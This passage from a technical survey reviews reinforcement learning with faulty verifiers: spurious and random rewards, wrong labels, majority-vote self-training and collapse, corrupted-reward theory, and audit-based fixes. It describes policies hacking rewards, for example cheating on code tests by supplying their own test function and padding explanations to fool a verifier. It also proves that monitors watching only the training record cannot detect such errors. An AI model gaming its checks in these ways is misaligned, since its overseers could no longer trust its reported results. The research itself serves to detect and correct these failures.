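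For code, developers can look for weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted which problems' tests would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of these false positives. In Zhang's experiment, that would mainly have made the training reward a more reliable measure, since the false positives did little harm to accuracy.

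### A synthesis of 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect. Studies that call imperfect verifiers good enough and studies that call noisy data destructive tested different kinds of error, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

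The conclusion explains results better than it predicts them. The survey counts the incomplete code tests among the errors a policy can't exploit, but its evidence is that small models didn't exploit them. By the same reasoning, Egashira and colleagues' "python" verifier would have looked safe if they had tried it only on the instruction-tuned model.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Models can differ in how readily they exploit errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first trained on examples that included a little cheating. Two Qwen models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, while the other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, rarely or never cheated.

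Researchers have tested defences even less. Only seven of the studies tried to stop a policy from exploiting false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents that use tools to carry out long tasks, although audits have found exploitable errors in those verifiers too.

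## Can a model improve on wrong, random or self-generated rewards?

Some language models score much higher on mathematics tests after training on random or wrong rewards. The gains depend heavily on the model and the test, and seem to come mostly from abilities the model already had. Rewards that a model generates itself, such as a majority vote over its own answers, can also help at first. But in long runs on large datasets, they have led to collapse unless outside checks corrected some of the rewards.

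### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
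| Wrong labels | Matching a majority answer that disagrees with the key | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards have J = 0, so the theory of random errors predicts no learning. Many of the rewarded answers are correct, but this doesn't help because GRPO also lowers the probability of the unrewarded answers, which are just as likely to be correct.

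The effect rarely carried over to other model families. With random or wrong rewards, Llama and OLMo models mostly barely changed or got worse. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions were written after the model's training data ended. The four flawed rewards changed its accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Part of the gain on MATH-500 may reflect a low starting score. Shao and colleagues found that the model's accuracy before training depended strongly on the prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised evaluations and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least improve accuracy more than a better prompt does.

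### A habit amplified by clipping

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, though the model couldn't run it. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%, and accuracy rose with it.

Much of the gain from random rewards is available without training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15.0 points, about 70% of that gain. This kind of improvement requires a model that already has a useful coding habit to amplify. The same opening sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

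Rewarding any answer that contained "python" also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although rewarding the same word ruined the models in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. The difference fits their idea of conditional advantage, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers with code were better than those without. But code can't be the whole explanation, because training on wrong labels raised MATH-500 accuracy just as much when answers with Python received no reward. Repeating itself less may also help the model.

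Clipping may explain how random rewards strengthen a habit. GRPO often reuses a batch of answers for several small updates. Clipping stops these updates from pushing a token (a word or part of a word) once its probability has moved more than about 20% in the direction of the push. For a token with probability 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping can cancel downward pushes on this token but never upward ones. Random pushes would otherwise balance out, so likely tokens become more likely on average.

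Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways, and none of these runs reproduced the rise in use of code and accuracy within 650 updates. Further runs without clipping improved or got worse by chance. They made clipping the main explanation in their February 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained the same model on random rewards, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

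That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares sizes within one update, and a consistent bias accumulates across updates while random pushes mostly cancel. After 300 updates, a consistent push one-seventeenth the size of the random ones would have moved the policy about as far. The two sets of runs don't settle the question either, because results without clipping vary so much.

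### Test questions seen before

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen the test questions during its original training, a problem called benchmark contamination. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the models couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

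*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards may only make the model more likely to recall stored answers. This would explain the small gains on the 2025 AIME. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it hadn't only memorised final answers.

A model doesn't seem to need familiar training problems to improve on random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on strings of random tokens, which gave the model no problem to remember. The results for an OLMo-2 model differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Apparently, the instruction alone can bring out existing skills, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

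### Stronger starting models

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. They tested a Llama model trained on the solutions of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates, but training broke down at around update 150. With clipping, its gains were similar to those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less, although it too may have seen the test questions. On harder problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B drifted without improving much, while the Llama model and the larger QwQ-32B improved.

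The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen2.5-Math, and contamination isn't enough to produce it. Contamination may still play a role, though, because the Llama model's base and teacher models both show signs of exposure to MATH-500.

The theory behind the proposal is less convincing. In a group of G answers with n correct, random rewards remove an average of

n(G − n)/G

from the total credit that correct answers should receive. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. But this is all the credit that a perfect verifier would have given. A strong model loses less only because it has less left to learn. The formula may help explain why its training is steadier, but it doesn't explain why the model improves. It also gives a loss of 1.75 when only two answers are correct.

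Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations are also compatible. *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with spurious rewards as a control and testing new methods on several model families. If a new reward does no better than a random one, the gain is little evidence of the reward's quality.

### Wrong labels after rechecking

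Another problem with the result for wrong labels is that some of the labels were correct. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list the acceptable answers to each problem. They then compared these with Shao and colleagues' "wrong" labels, using a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge, and removed 16.4% of the labels as a result. Some problems had several correct answers but only one in the answer key, and in other cases the original checker had missed an equivalent form of the correct answer.

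Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 wrong labels left it 9.0 points less accurate on MATH-500 than training on clean data. The gap was 10.0 points on the AIME competition and 8.5 on the AMC competition. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the gap on MATH-500 was only 5.0 points. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain some of the difference.

Training on wrong labels also did no better than rewarding the format alone, and it seems to have narrowed what the model could do. When the model had several attempts at each problem, it solved up to 6.1 percentage points fewer problems than before training. These findings don't affect the result for random rewards, which don't use labels.

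Changing the algorithm didn't solve the problem of wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to plain GRPO, including forward correction with the true error rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data, and none beat GRPO trained on the same wrong labels by more than two points on every benchmark.

Human errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries in SQL, and corrected them. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version. On test questions with corrected labels, the models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected one. Forward correction gave no consistent improvement.

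This is stronger evidence than the mathematics experiment because it involved real errors and larger models from several developers. The test set had only about 500 questions, so the size of each gap is uncertain, but all five models did worse with the original labels.

### Wrong labels the model can produce

A wrong label can mislead a policy only if the policy sometimes gives that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues call such labels active and other wrong labels inactive in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026).

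Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the policy writes eight answers. If the label is 5,000 and no answer matches it, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If the label is 14 and two answers match it, both get an advantage of +1.73, and every correct answer gets −0.58. The two labels differ only in degree, since a language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability. The effect of a wrong label depends on how often the policy's sampled answers match it.

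Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 24.8%. The relabelled columns give results for a method that replaces suspicious labels during training.

| Wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, relabelled | Active | Active, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
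| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

When 90% of the labels were wrong but inactive, the policy still gained more than 11 points from the other 80 problems, whereas it ended up worse than before training when the wrong labels were active.

Zhu and Kang's labels were active because they came from the model's own wrong answers. The policy matched them easily and collected 149% more reward than with correct labels. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as labels, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Most of these labels were probably inactive, so such a large fall is surprising. One likely reason is that GRPO magnifies rare matches. If one answer in a group of 16 happens to match, it gets an advantage of +3.87, even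 though it is almost always wrong.

Relabelling works because what the policy learns from correctly labelled problems early in training also improves its answers to mislabelled ones. Yang and colleagues replace a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer was also the most common in earlier rounds and its share of the policy's answers is rising. In a run with 50% active errors, the most common answer was correct for more than 90% of the problems that met both conditions.

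Small-loss selection works fairly well for classifiers with random label errors, but it did worst among the noisy-label methods. With 50% active errors, it lowered average accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1%. In RLVR, a low loss often just means that all the answers to a problem earned the same reward.

### Majority votes as labels

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses no outside labels. The policy answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model trained on the test questions without their answers. Contamination may also have contributed to this gain. Shao and colleagues found that TTRL often failed to improve models from other families.

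At the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Even when a label is wrong, a wrong answer usually doesn't match it, so the answer correctly gets no reward.

Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to each of 100 problems. On 37 problems the most common answer is correct, so every reward is correct. On the other 63, all the answers are wrong and the most common one appears only twice. Those two answers wrongly receive a reward, while the other 14 correctly receive none.

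| Majority label | Problems | Answers | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37 | 592 | 592 |
| Wrong | 63 | 1,008 | 882 |
| Total | 100 | 1,600 | 1,474 (92%) |

The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal. On the 63 problems with wrong labels, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer and gives it an advantage of +2.65. Training can still help if what the policy learns from the other 37 problems carries over.

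### Why self-generated rewards collapse

Other methods reward a model's confidence, for instance the probability it gives to its own answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all these rewards, like majority voting, strengthen the model's existing preferences.

When the reward is majority voting with a KL penalty of size β, a full round of training would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer with a probability of 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct. Real training moves only part of the way in each round. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time with a confidence reward, its preferred answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three of them.

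They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. Majority voting did as well as correct labels at first, but later the observed reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Better settings delayed this, but even the most stable ones led to collapse after about 1,000 updates.

Some confidence rewards failed faster because of their own flaws. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens favours short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for 10 tokens and about 0.00003 for 100. Rewards that average the model's certainty over tokens led to repetitive text, since repeated words are easy to predict.

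Yang and colleagues compared some of these methods on their 800 problems. Each of three confidence rewards lowered the model's accuracy, from 24.8% to between 17.3% and 20.6%. Majority voting raised it to 36.9%, slightly higher than training with half the labels wrong did.

Whether the model collapses depends heavily on the size of the dataset. In runs of 600 updates, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but always saw it with 512 or more. Training on small datasets also changed the model's overall behaviour much less. This helps explain TTRL's success, because test sets are usually small. In one run on 32 problems, nearly all the majority labels were wrong, but the model still improved on other problems.

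How long training stays stable also depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates, while a Qwen model trained on a stronger model's solutions stayed stable throughout. Among seven models, those that stayed stable longer also gained more from training on correct labels. He et al. therefore suggest choosing a starting model by doing a short training run without labels.

A model can lose the ability to solve some problems without its average accuracy falling. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which, after majority-vote training, the models could no longer solve 21.6% of the problems and had newly learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

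### Repair with a few outside checks

A small amount of outside information can prevent the collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a method in which a majority answer counts only if the system can prove it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Averaged over nine benchmarks, one model scored 35.40% with this check and 35.56% with correct labels. About 15% of the answers the check accepted were wrong, since a valid proof can still prove the wrong statement.

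Another study used correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random. In a third study, a verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39% improved on majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using its verdicts to adjust the weight of each vote helped, but using them to discard answers did harm. Methods that stabilise training without outside information have only delayed collapse.

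A model can sometimes check its own answers, if checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model's judgments became less accurate at around update 200, as the policy started to exploit them, but then recovered, and true performance kept rising. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

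## Can training data alone reveal that the reward is wrong?

Training data alone generally can't reveal that the reward is wrong. A faulty reward and a perfect one can produce the same data, so no program given only those data can tell them apart. Developers need outside information, such as knowledge of the task, a second source of feedback or an expert's check on some of the accepted answers. In one small experiment, a policy trained without such checks was right 2% of the time, and one trained with checks on a quarter of its accepted answers was right 95% of the time.

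### The corrupted-reward model

An agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built a mathematical model of such failures. The agent moves between states, each of which has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function C turns this into the reward the agent observes:

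observed reward in state s = Cₛ(true reward in state s)

In most states C changes nothing, but in the lagoon it turns a low reward into a high one. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the truth. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the worlds it might be in.

Another of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. Suppose the robot can stay in the kitchen, where the sensor reads 0, or in the shower, where it reads 1.

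| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0 | 1 |
| True reward in world A | 0 | 1 |
| True reward in world B | 1 | 0 |

The robot gets the same readings in both worlds, so it spends the same share f of its time in the shower in both. It loses 1 − f per step in world A and f per step in world B. At least one of these losses is 0.5 or more, and the worst possible loss per step is 1.

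The no-free-lunch theorem extends this argument to any number of states. If every true reward and every kind of corruption is possible, then every world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. Any agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at each step. So no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst agent.

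### Why a good prior isn't enough

Suppose the robot knows that at most one reading is wrong. That rules out world B, where both are wrong. The true rewards for kitchen and shower could still be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). In all three cases, the shower's reward is at least as high as the kitchen's, so the robot can safely choose the shower.

This reasoning fails once two readings can be wrong. Suppose there are six rooms with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. A Bayesian robot starts with a prior, its initial estimate of how likely each possible set of true rewards is, and updates it using the readings. If errors are rare under the prior, the robot settles in room 6. If room 6 is actually worth 1/6 and room 1 is worth 1, the robot gets 5/6 less reward at every step than it would in room 1, and no further reading will contradict its choice.

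Everitt and colleagues prove that the long-run regret per step can reach 1 − 1/n with n such rooms, both for this robot and for one that maximises observed reward. A different prior might send the robot to a different room, but that room would be the worst in some other world. But the result concerns only the worst world. If the prior matches how often such errors occur, the Bayesian robot does as well as possible on average.

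### Several sources for the same state

The robot has difficulty because it learns about the shower only while standing in it. If a person in the kitchen can also tell it what a shower is worth, it can compare that report with the one it gets in the shower. The table again assumes that the robot hears corrupted reports in at most one room.

| What the robot can learn | Heard in the kitchen | Heard in the shower | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
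|---|---|---|---|
| Only about the current room | Kitchen 0 | Shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| About both rooms | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

Any other answer in the last row would require both rooms to be corrupt. If the two reports disagreed, the robot couldn't tell which was right, but with a third it could go with the majority. In general, if up to q states can be corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from the reports of more than 2q other states, or from the report of a single state known to be safe.

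This works only if the error depends on where the robot is, not on what it asks about. A supervisor who wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful will give the same wrong answer in every room, just as Kohli's nine language models often shared the same mistakes. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) turned the idea into practical algorithms that remove the incentive to tamper with a user's feedback. Its proof also makes the strong assumption that the corruption doesn't depend on the question.

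### Choosing at random among good-looking states

An agent with no second source can limit its loss by not insisting on the highest reading. A quantilising agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ. Suppose there are 100 states, one of which may be corrupt, and at least a tenth of them have a true reward of 0.9 or more. With δ = 0.9, about ten or more states qualify and at most one is a trap, so the agent can expect a true reward of at least about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If good states are similarly common at every level of reward, and the agent can stay in any state it chooses, the best threshold gives

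regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

where q of the n states can be corrupt. When 0.1% of states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, the goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward. The last row is calculated from the tile rewards, assuming the agent is equally likely to choose any tile above the threshold and stays there.

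| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random choice, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Random choice, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Random choice, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Expected from an even draw | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Random choice did much better with two or four goal tiles, though individual runs varied widely because each depended on one draw. All three thresholds select the same tiles, yet their performance differed with one goal tile, and the researchers don't explain why.

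The method depends on good states outnumbering corrupt ones. On a hard mathematics problem, a policy may produce far more wrongly accepted answers than correct ones, so a random choice among accepted answers would usually be wrong.

### Two forces that spread wrongly accepted answers

Moya and colleagues study the same problem in RLVR. They divide a policy's answers into correct ones, wrongly accepted ones and rejected ones. They assume that the verifier stays fixed during training and makes no false negatives, so every correct answer is accepted. If a is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and w is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then

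share of correct answers = a × (1 − w)

The reward depends only on a, so if a rises from 60% to 80% while w rises from 30% to 50%, the reward looks much better even though correct answers fall from 42% to 40%.

To find out when w grows, the researchers treat training as a smooth climb along the exact gradient of the average reward. For each group of answers, let s be the direction in the network's adjustable numbers that raises the log-probability of that group fastest. The wrong share w grows when

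w × |s_wrong − s_correct|² + (s_wrong − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) > 0

The first term, hack bias, is never negative. Wrongly accepted answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the more common they are, the harder training pushes towards them. The second term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour wrongly accepted answers even more. For example, learning a tidy answer format might help a policy copy a faulty hint more than it helps the policy solve the problem.

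In the simplest case, a prompt has one answer of each kind, and the policy can adjust each answer's score separately. Hack bias is then 2w and leakage is −1, so the wrong answer becomes more likely relative to the correct one whenever it is already more common.

A network's answers share parameters, which moves this tipping point. Moya and colleagues simulated a small policy with four parameters that chose among 48 possible answers to each of eight prompts. The verifier accepted two-thirds of the answers at the start. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4w, which puts the initial tipping point at 25%.

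| Wrong share of accepted answers at the start | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correct answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | +1.0 | Fell |

The reward rose in all three cases. Changing only the features of the rejected answers also altered the leakage. When the wrong share started at 30%, one such change made correct answers rise throughout training, and another made them fall almost from the start.

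### Why the training record is identical

Moya and colleagues prove that watching training isn't enough for a monitor to notice the growing share of errors, even if it can see every prompt, answer and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. They compare two worlds with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong.

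If the same training program starts in both worlds with the same model and random numbers, it draws the same prompt and the policy writes the same answer. The verifier gives the same verdict, because the verdict depends on the answer and not on the hidden truth. The program therefore makes the same update, and the second step begins from the same policy. The same argument applies to each later step, so the two records match however long training lasts.

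Three limits follow.

- **Detection:** A monitor that uses only the record raises the same alarms in both worlds. If it catches errors 90% of the time in the second world, it also raises a false alarm 90% of the time in the first.
- **Identification:** Knowing that errors exist doesn't help to locate them. Take the second world and swap the labels of all accepted answers, so that correct ones become wrong and wrong ones become correct. The record stays the same, so any guess about a particular answer is right in one of these worlds and wrong in the other.
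- **Selective control:** A change to training that makes wrongly accepted answers rarer in one of the swapped worlds makes correct answers rarer in the other. No method based on the record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

The third limit also applies to the KL penalty. If training starts from the reference model, the penalty keeps the divergence K below (1 − a₀)/β, where a₀ is the initial acceptance rate, and the probability of a wrongly accepted answer can change by at most √(K/2). With a₀ = 0.7 and β = 1, the change is at most 39 percentage points. With β = 0.01, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't restrict the change at all. Even a strong penalty limits only the size of the change and doesn't determine whether the probability rises or falls.

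These limits hold without the assumption of no false negatives, because allowing more kinds of error only adds possible worlds. The growth analysis and the remedy rely on that assumption more, since both treat every correct answer as accepted.

### Auditing accepted answers

An audit shows whether an accepted answer is actually correct, which rules out every possible set of true labels that disagrees with the result. Training can then lower the probability of the errors the audit finds, but this can also lower the probability of correct answers, because both depend on the same parameters.

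Moya and colleagues avoid this with a projection. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate and h the gradient of the probability of a wrongly accepted answer, estimated from the audits. They remove the part of h that lies along g and subtract the rest from the update:

update = g − λ × (h − (g · h / |g|²) × g)

The correction is perpendicular to g, so adding it to a small step doesn't change how much acceptance grows. Accepted answers are either correct or wrong, so any probability the correction takes from wrong accepted answers goes to correct ones.

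For example, let g = (2, 0) and h = (1, 0.5). The table compares two corrections, with λ chosen so that wrong answers fall at the same rate under both.

| Update | Change in correct answers | Change in wrongly accepted answers | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | +2.0 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Unprojected correction, λ = 2.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Projected correction, λ = 12 | +5.0 | −1.0 | +4.0 |

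The projected correction has to be more than twice as long to have this effect, because only part of h remains after the projection. If h pointed in exactly the same direction as g, nothing would remain and the method couldn't work.

Auditing every accepted answer is expensive. If each accepted answer instead has a known probability ρ of being audited, counting each error found 1/ρ times keeps the estimate of h correct on average. With ρ = 0.25, each error found counts as four. However, the estimate varies more than it would with a full audit, and a single update may go in the wrong direction.

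### The digit-replacement test

To test the method on a language model, the researchers had Qwen2-0.5B replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. An answer was correct only if all 12 digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint that was right in the last two digits and wrong somewhere before them, so copying it always earned the reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 answers. The table gives average percentages over five runs on test prompts.

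| Training | Correct | Wrongly accepted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 30.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 |
| GRPO without audits | 2.2 | 97.2 | 99.4 |
| All accepted answers audited, unprojected | 98.4 | 1.2 | 99.7 |
| All accepted answers audited, projected | 97.2 | 1.7 | 98.9 |
| A quarter audited, unprojected | 96.1 | 3.4 | 99.5 |
| A quarter audited, projected | 95.2 | 4.4 | 99.5 |

Without audits, the acceptance rate was 99.4% despite an almost complete failure. When a quarter of accepted answers were audited, the projected method needed only about 72 audits per run.

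The final improvement came from the audits rather than the projection. With full auditing, accuracy after five rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it, but projection had no advantage by the end. The unprojected correction amounts to deducting a fixed penalty from the reward of each wrongly accepted answer, so a much simpler method did just as well here by the end of training.

The task was also unusually easy to repair. The model had already learned the one obvious trick from demonstrations, so each error found was informative about nearly all the others.

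### Where to spend a limited number of audits

Random audits can fail on harder tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by supplying its own test function. They audited about a third of accepted programs and gave a large penalty to each cheat they caught. When they chose programs to audit at random, the share of programs that used this cheat rose from 24% at the start of training to between 46% and 56% late in training.

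They then audited whole groups of answers, starting with those that had the fewest accepted programs. Cheating fell almost to zero within about ten updates in all three runs, with about half as many audits. An uncaught cheat does the most damage in these groups because GRPO gives an accepted program a larger advantage when few others pass. In a group of 16, a single accepted program gets an advantage of about 3.75, while each of eight accepted programs gets about 0.97.

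The size of the penalty mattered too. If every accepted program in a group is a cheat, giving the cheats the same reward as an ordinary failure makes every advantage zero. The group then no longer trains the policy to cheat, but it doesn't discourage cheating either. Li and colleagues therefore set the reward for a caught cheat below the reward for a failure by the same amount that the reward for passing is above it, which reverses the advantages in such a group.

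They also tried random audits weighted by 1/ρ on a number puzzle. This reduced cheating, but final accuracy was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than when they audited the groups with the fewest accepted answers first. The weighted correction is right on average before GRPO normalises the rewards, but individual updates are erratic.

### How prior knowledge weakens the limits

The impossibility results cover every world that fits the verdicts, including ones where 2 + 2 = 5. Knowing something about the task can rule out many of these worlds. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) shows that an agent can find corrupt states if their rewards differ sharply enough from those of nearby states. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* instead uses the knowledge that a true general rule still works when the same problem is put in an equivalent form. Models are asked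 for such a rule, but some pass by listing the answers for the given examples, a shortcut that fails on the equivalent form. Checking for this failure eliminated the shortcuts in controlled training experiments.

A language model that reads the answers also brings outside knowledge, but that may not be enough. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, an agent's actions and the final result, and asked it whether the agent had cheated. The model was right only 36.4% of the time. It missed 65% of the cheats and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, for a J of about −0.28. *BenchShield* concludes that the record of actions contains too little information. But the model did worse than chance, so it may instead have misread the information it had.

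Developers can also test a verifier before training, using answers whose true quality they know. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision. One faulty verifier checked that the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, but not that they were all relevant. Before training, it ranked the worse of two explanations higher 20.8% of the time and tended to score explanations too highly.

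The policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts. The faulty verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871. In all ten replication runs, training on the faulty verifier did worse than training on the exact reward, by varying amounts.

### When the audits are wrong

The remedy assumes that audits are accurate. Li and colleagues make the same assumption about their stronger verifier. If an auditor marks correct answers as wrong, the correction discourages those answers. This is a realistic risk for code, since even Zhang's larger test sets rejected many correct programs.

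An audit doesn't resolve the ambiguity if it always misses a trick that also fools the verifier. The policy can keep using that trick, and the combined verdicts of verifier and auditor are as ambiguous as the verifier's alone. An imperfect audit is useful to the extent that its errors differ from the verifier's. Both the perfect verifier that Egashira and colleagues used for every second update and the outside checks that kept self-generated rewards from collapsing met this condition.

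### Trusted labels in classification

A similar ambiguity arises in classification. *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (2022) points out that training only on weak labels can lead to unlimited error, since those labels need not be related to the true ones. Researchers therefore usually assume access to a small set of trusted labels, as WeFEND does with its validation articles.

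*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) formalizes a parallel problem, in which more than half of a dataset may be corrupt. The corrupt part can look like a good dataset about something else, so a learner can produce only a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. A few trusted examples are enough to choose among the candidates, because each example rules some out, as an audit would. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), this can work with far fewer trusted examples than the data have dimensions.

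Trusted labels can also be used to measure the errors directly. The method in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) trains a classifier on the noisy labels, then averages its predictions over the trusted examples of each class to estimate the confusion matrix. Several noisy labels per example can sometimes replace trusted ones. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) cites a proof that this takes at least three informative labels per example, the same minimum as for the Dawid–Skene method. As with the robot's second opinions, this approach requires assumptions about how the sources err.

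A classifier can use one trusted set throughout training, but an audit of a policy's early answers may miss errors that appear later. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that wrongly accepted 32% of incorrect answers from a weaker model and 83% of those from a stronger one. Moya and colleagues' remedy will keep working only if the audits cover new answers as the policy changes.

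## How is a reward learned from unreliable human comparisons?

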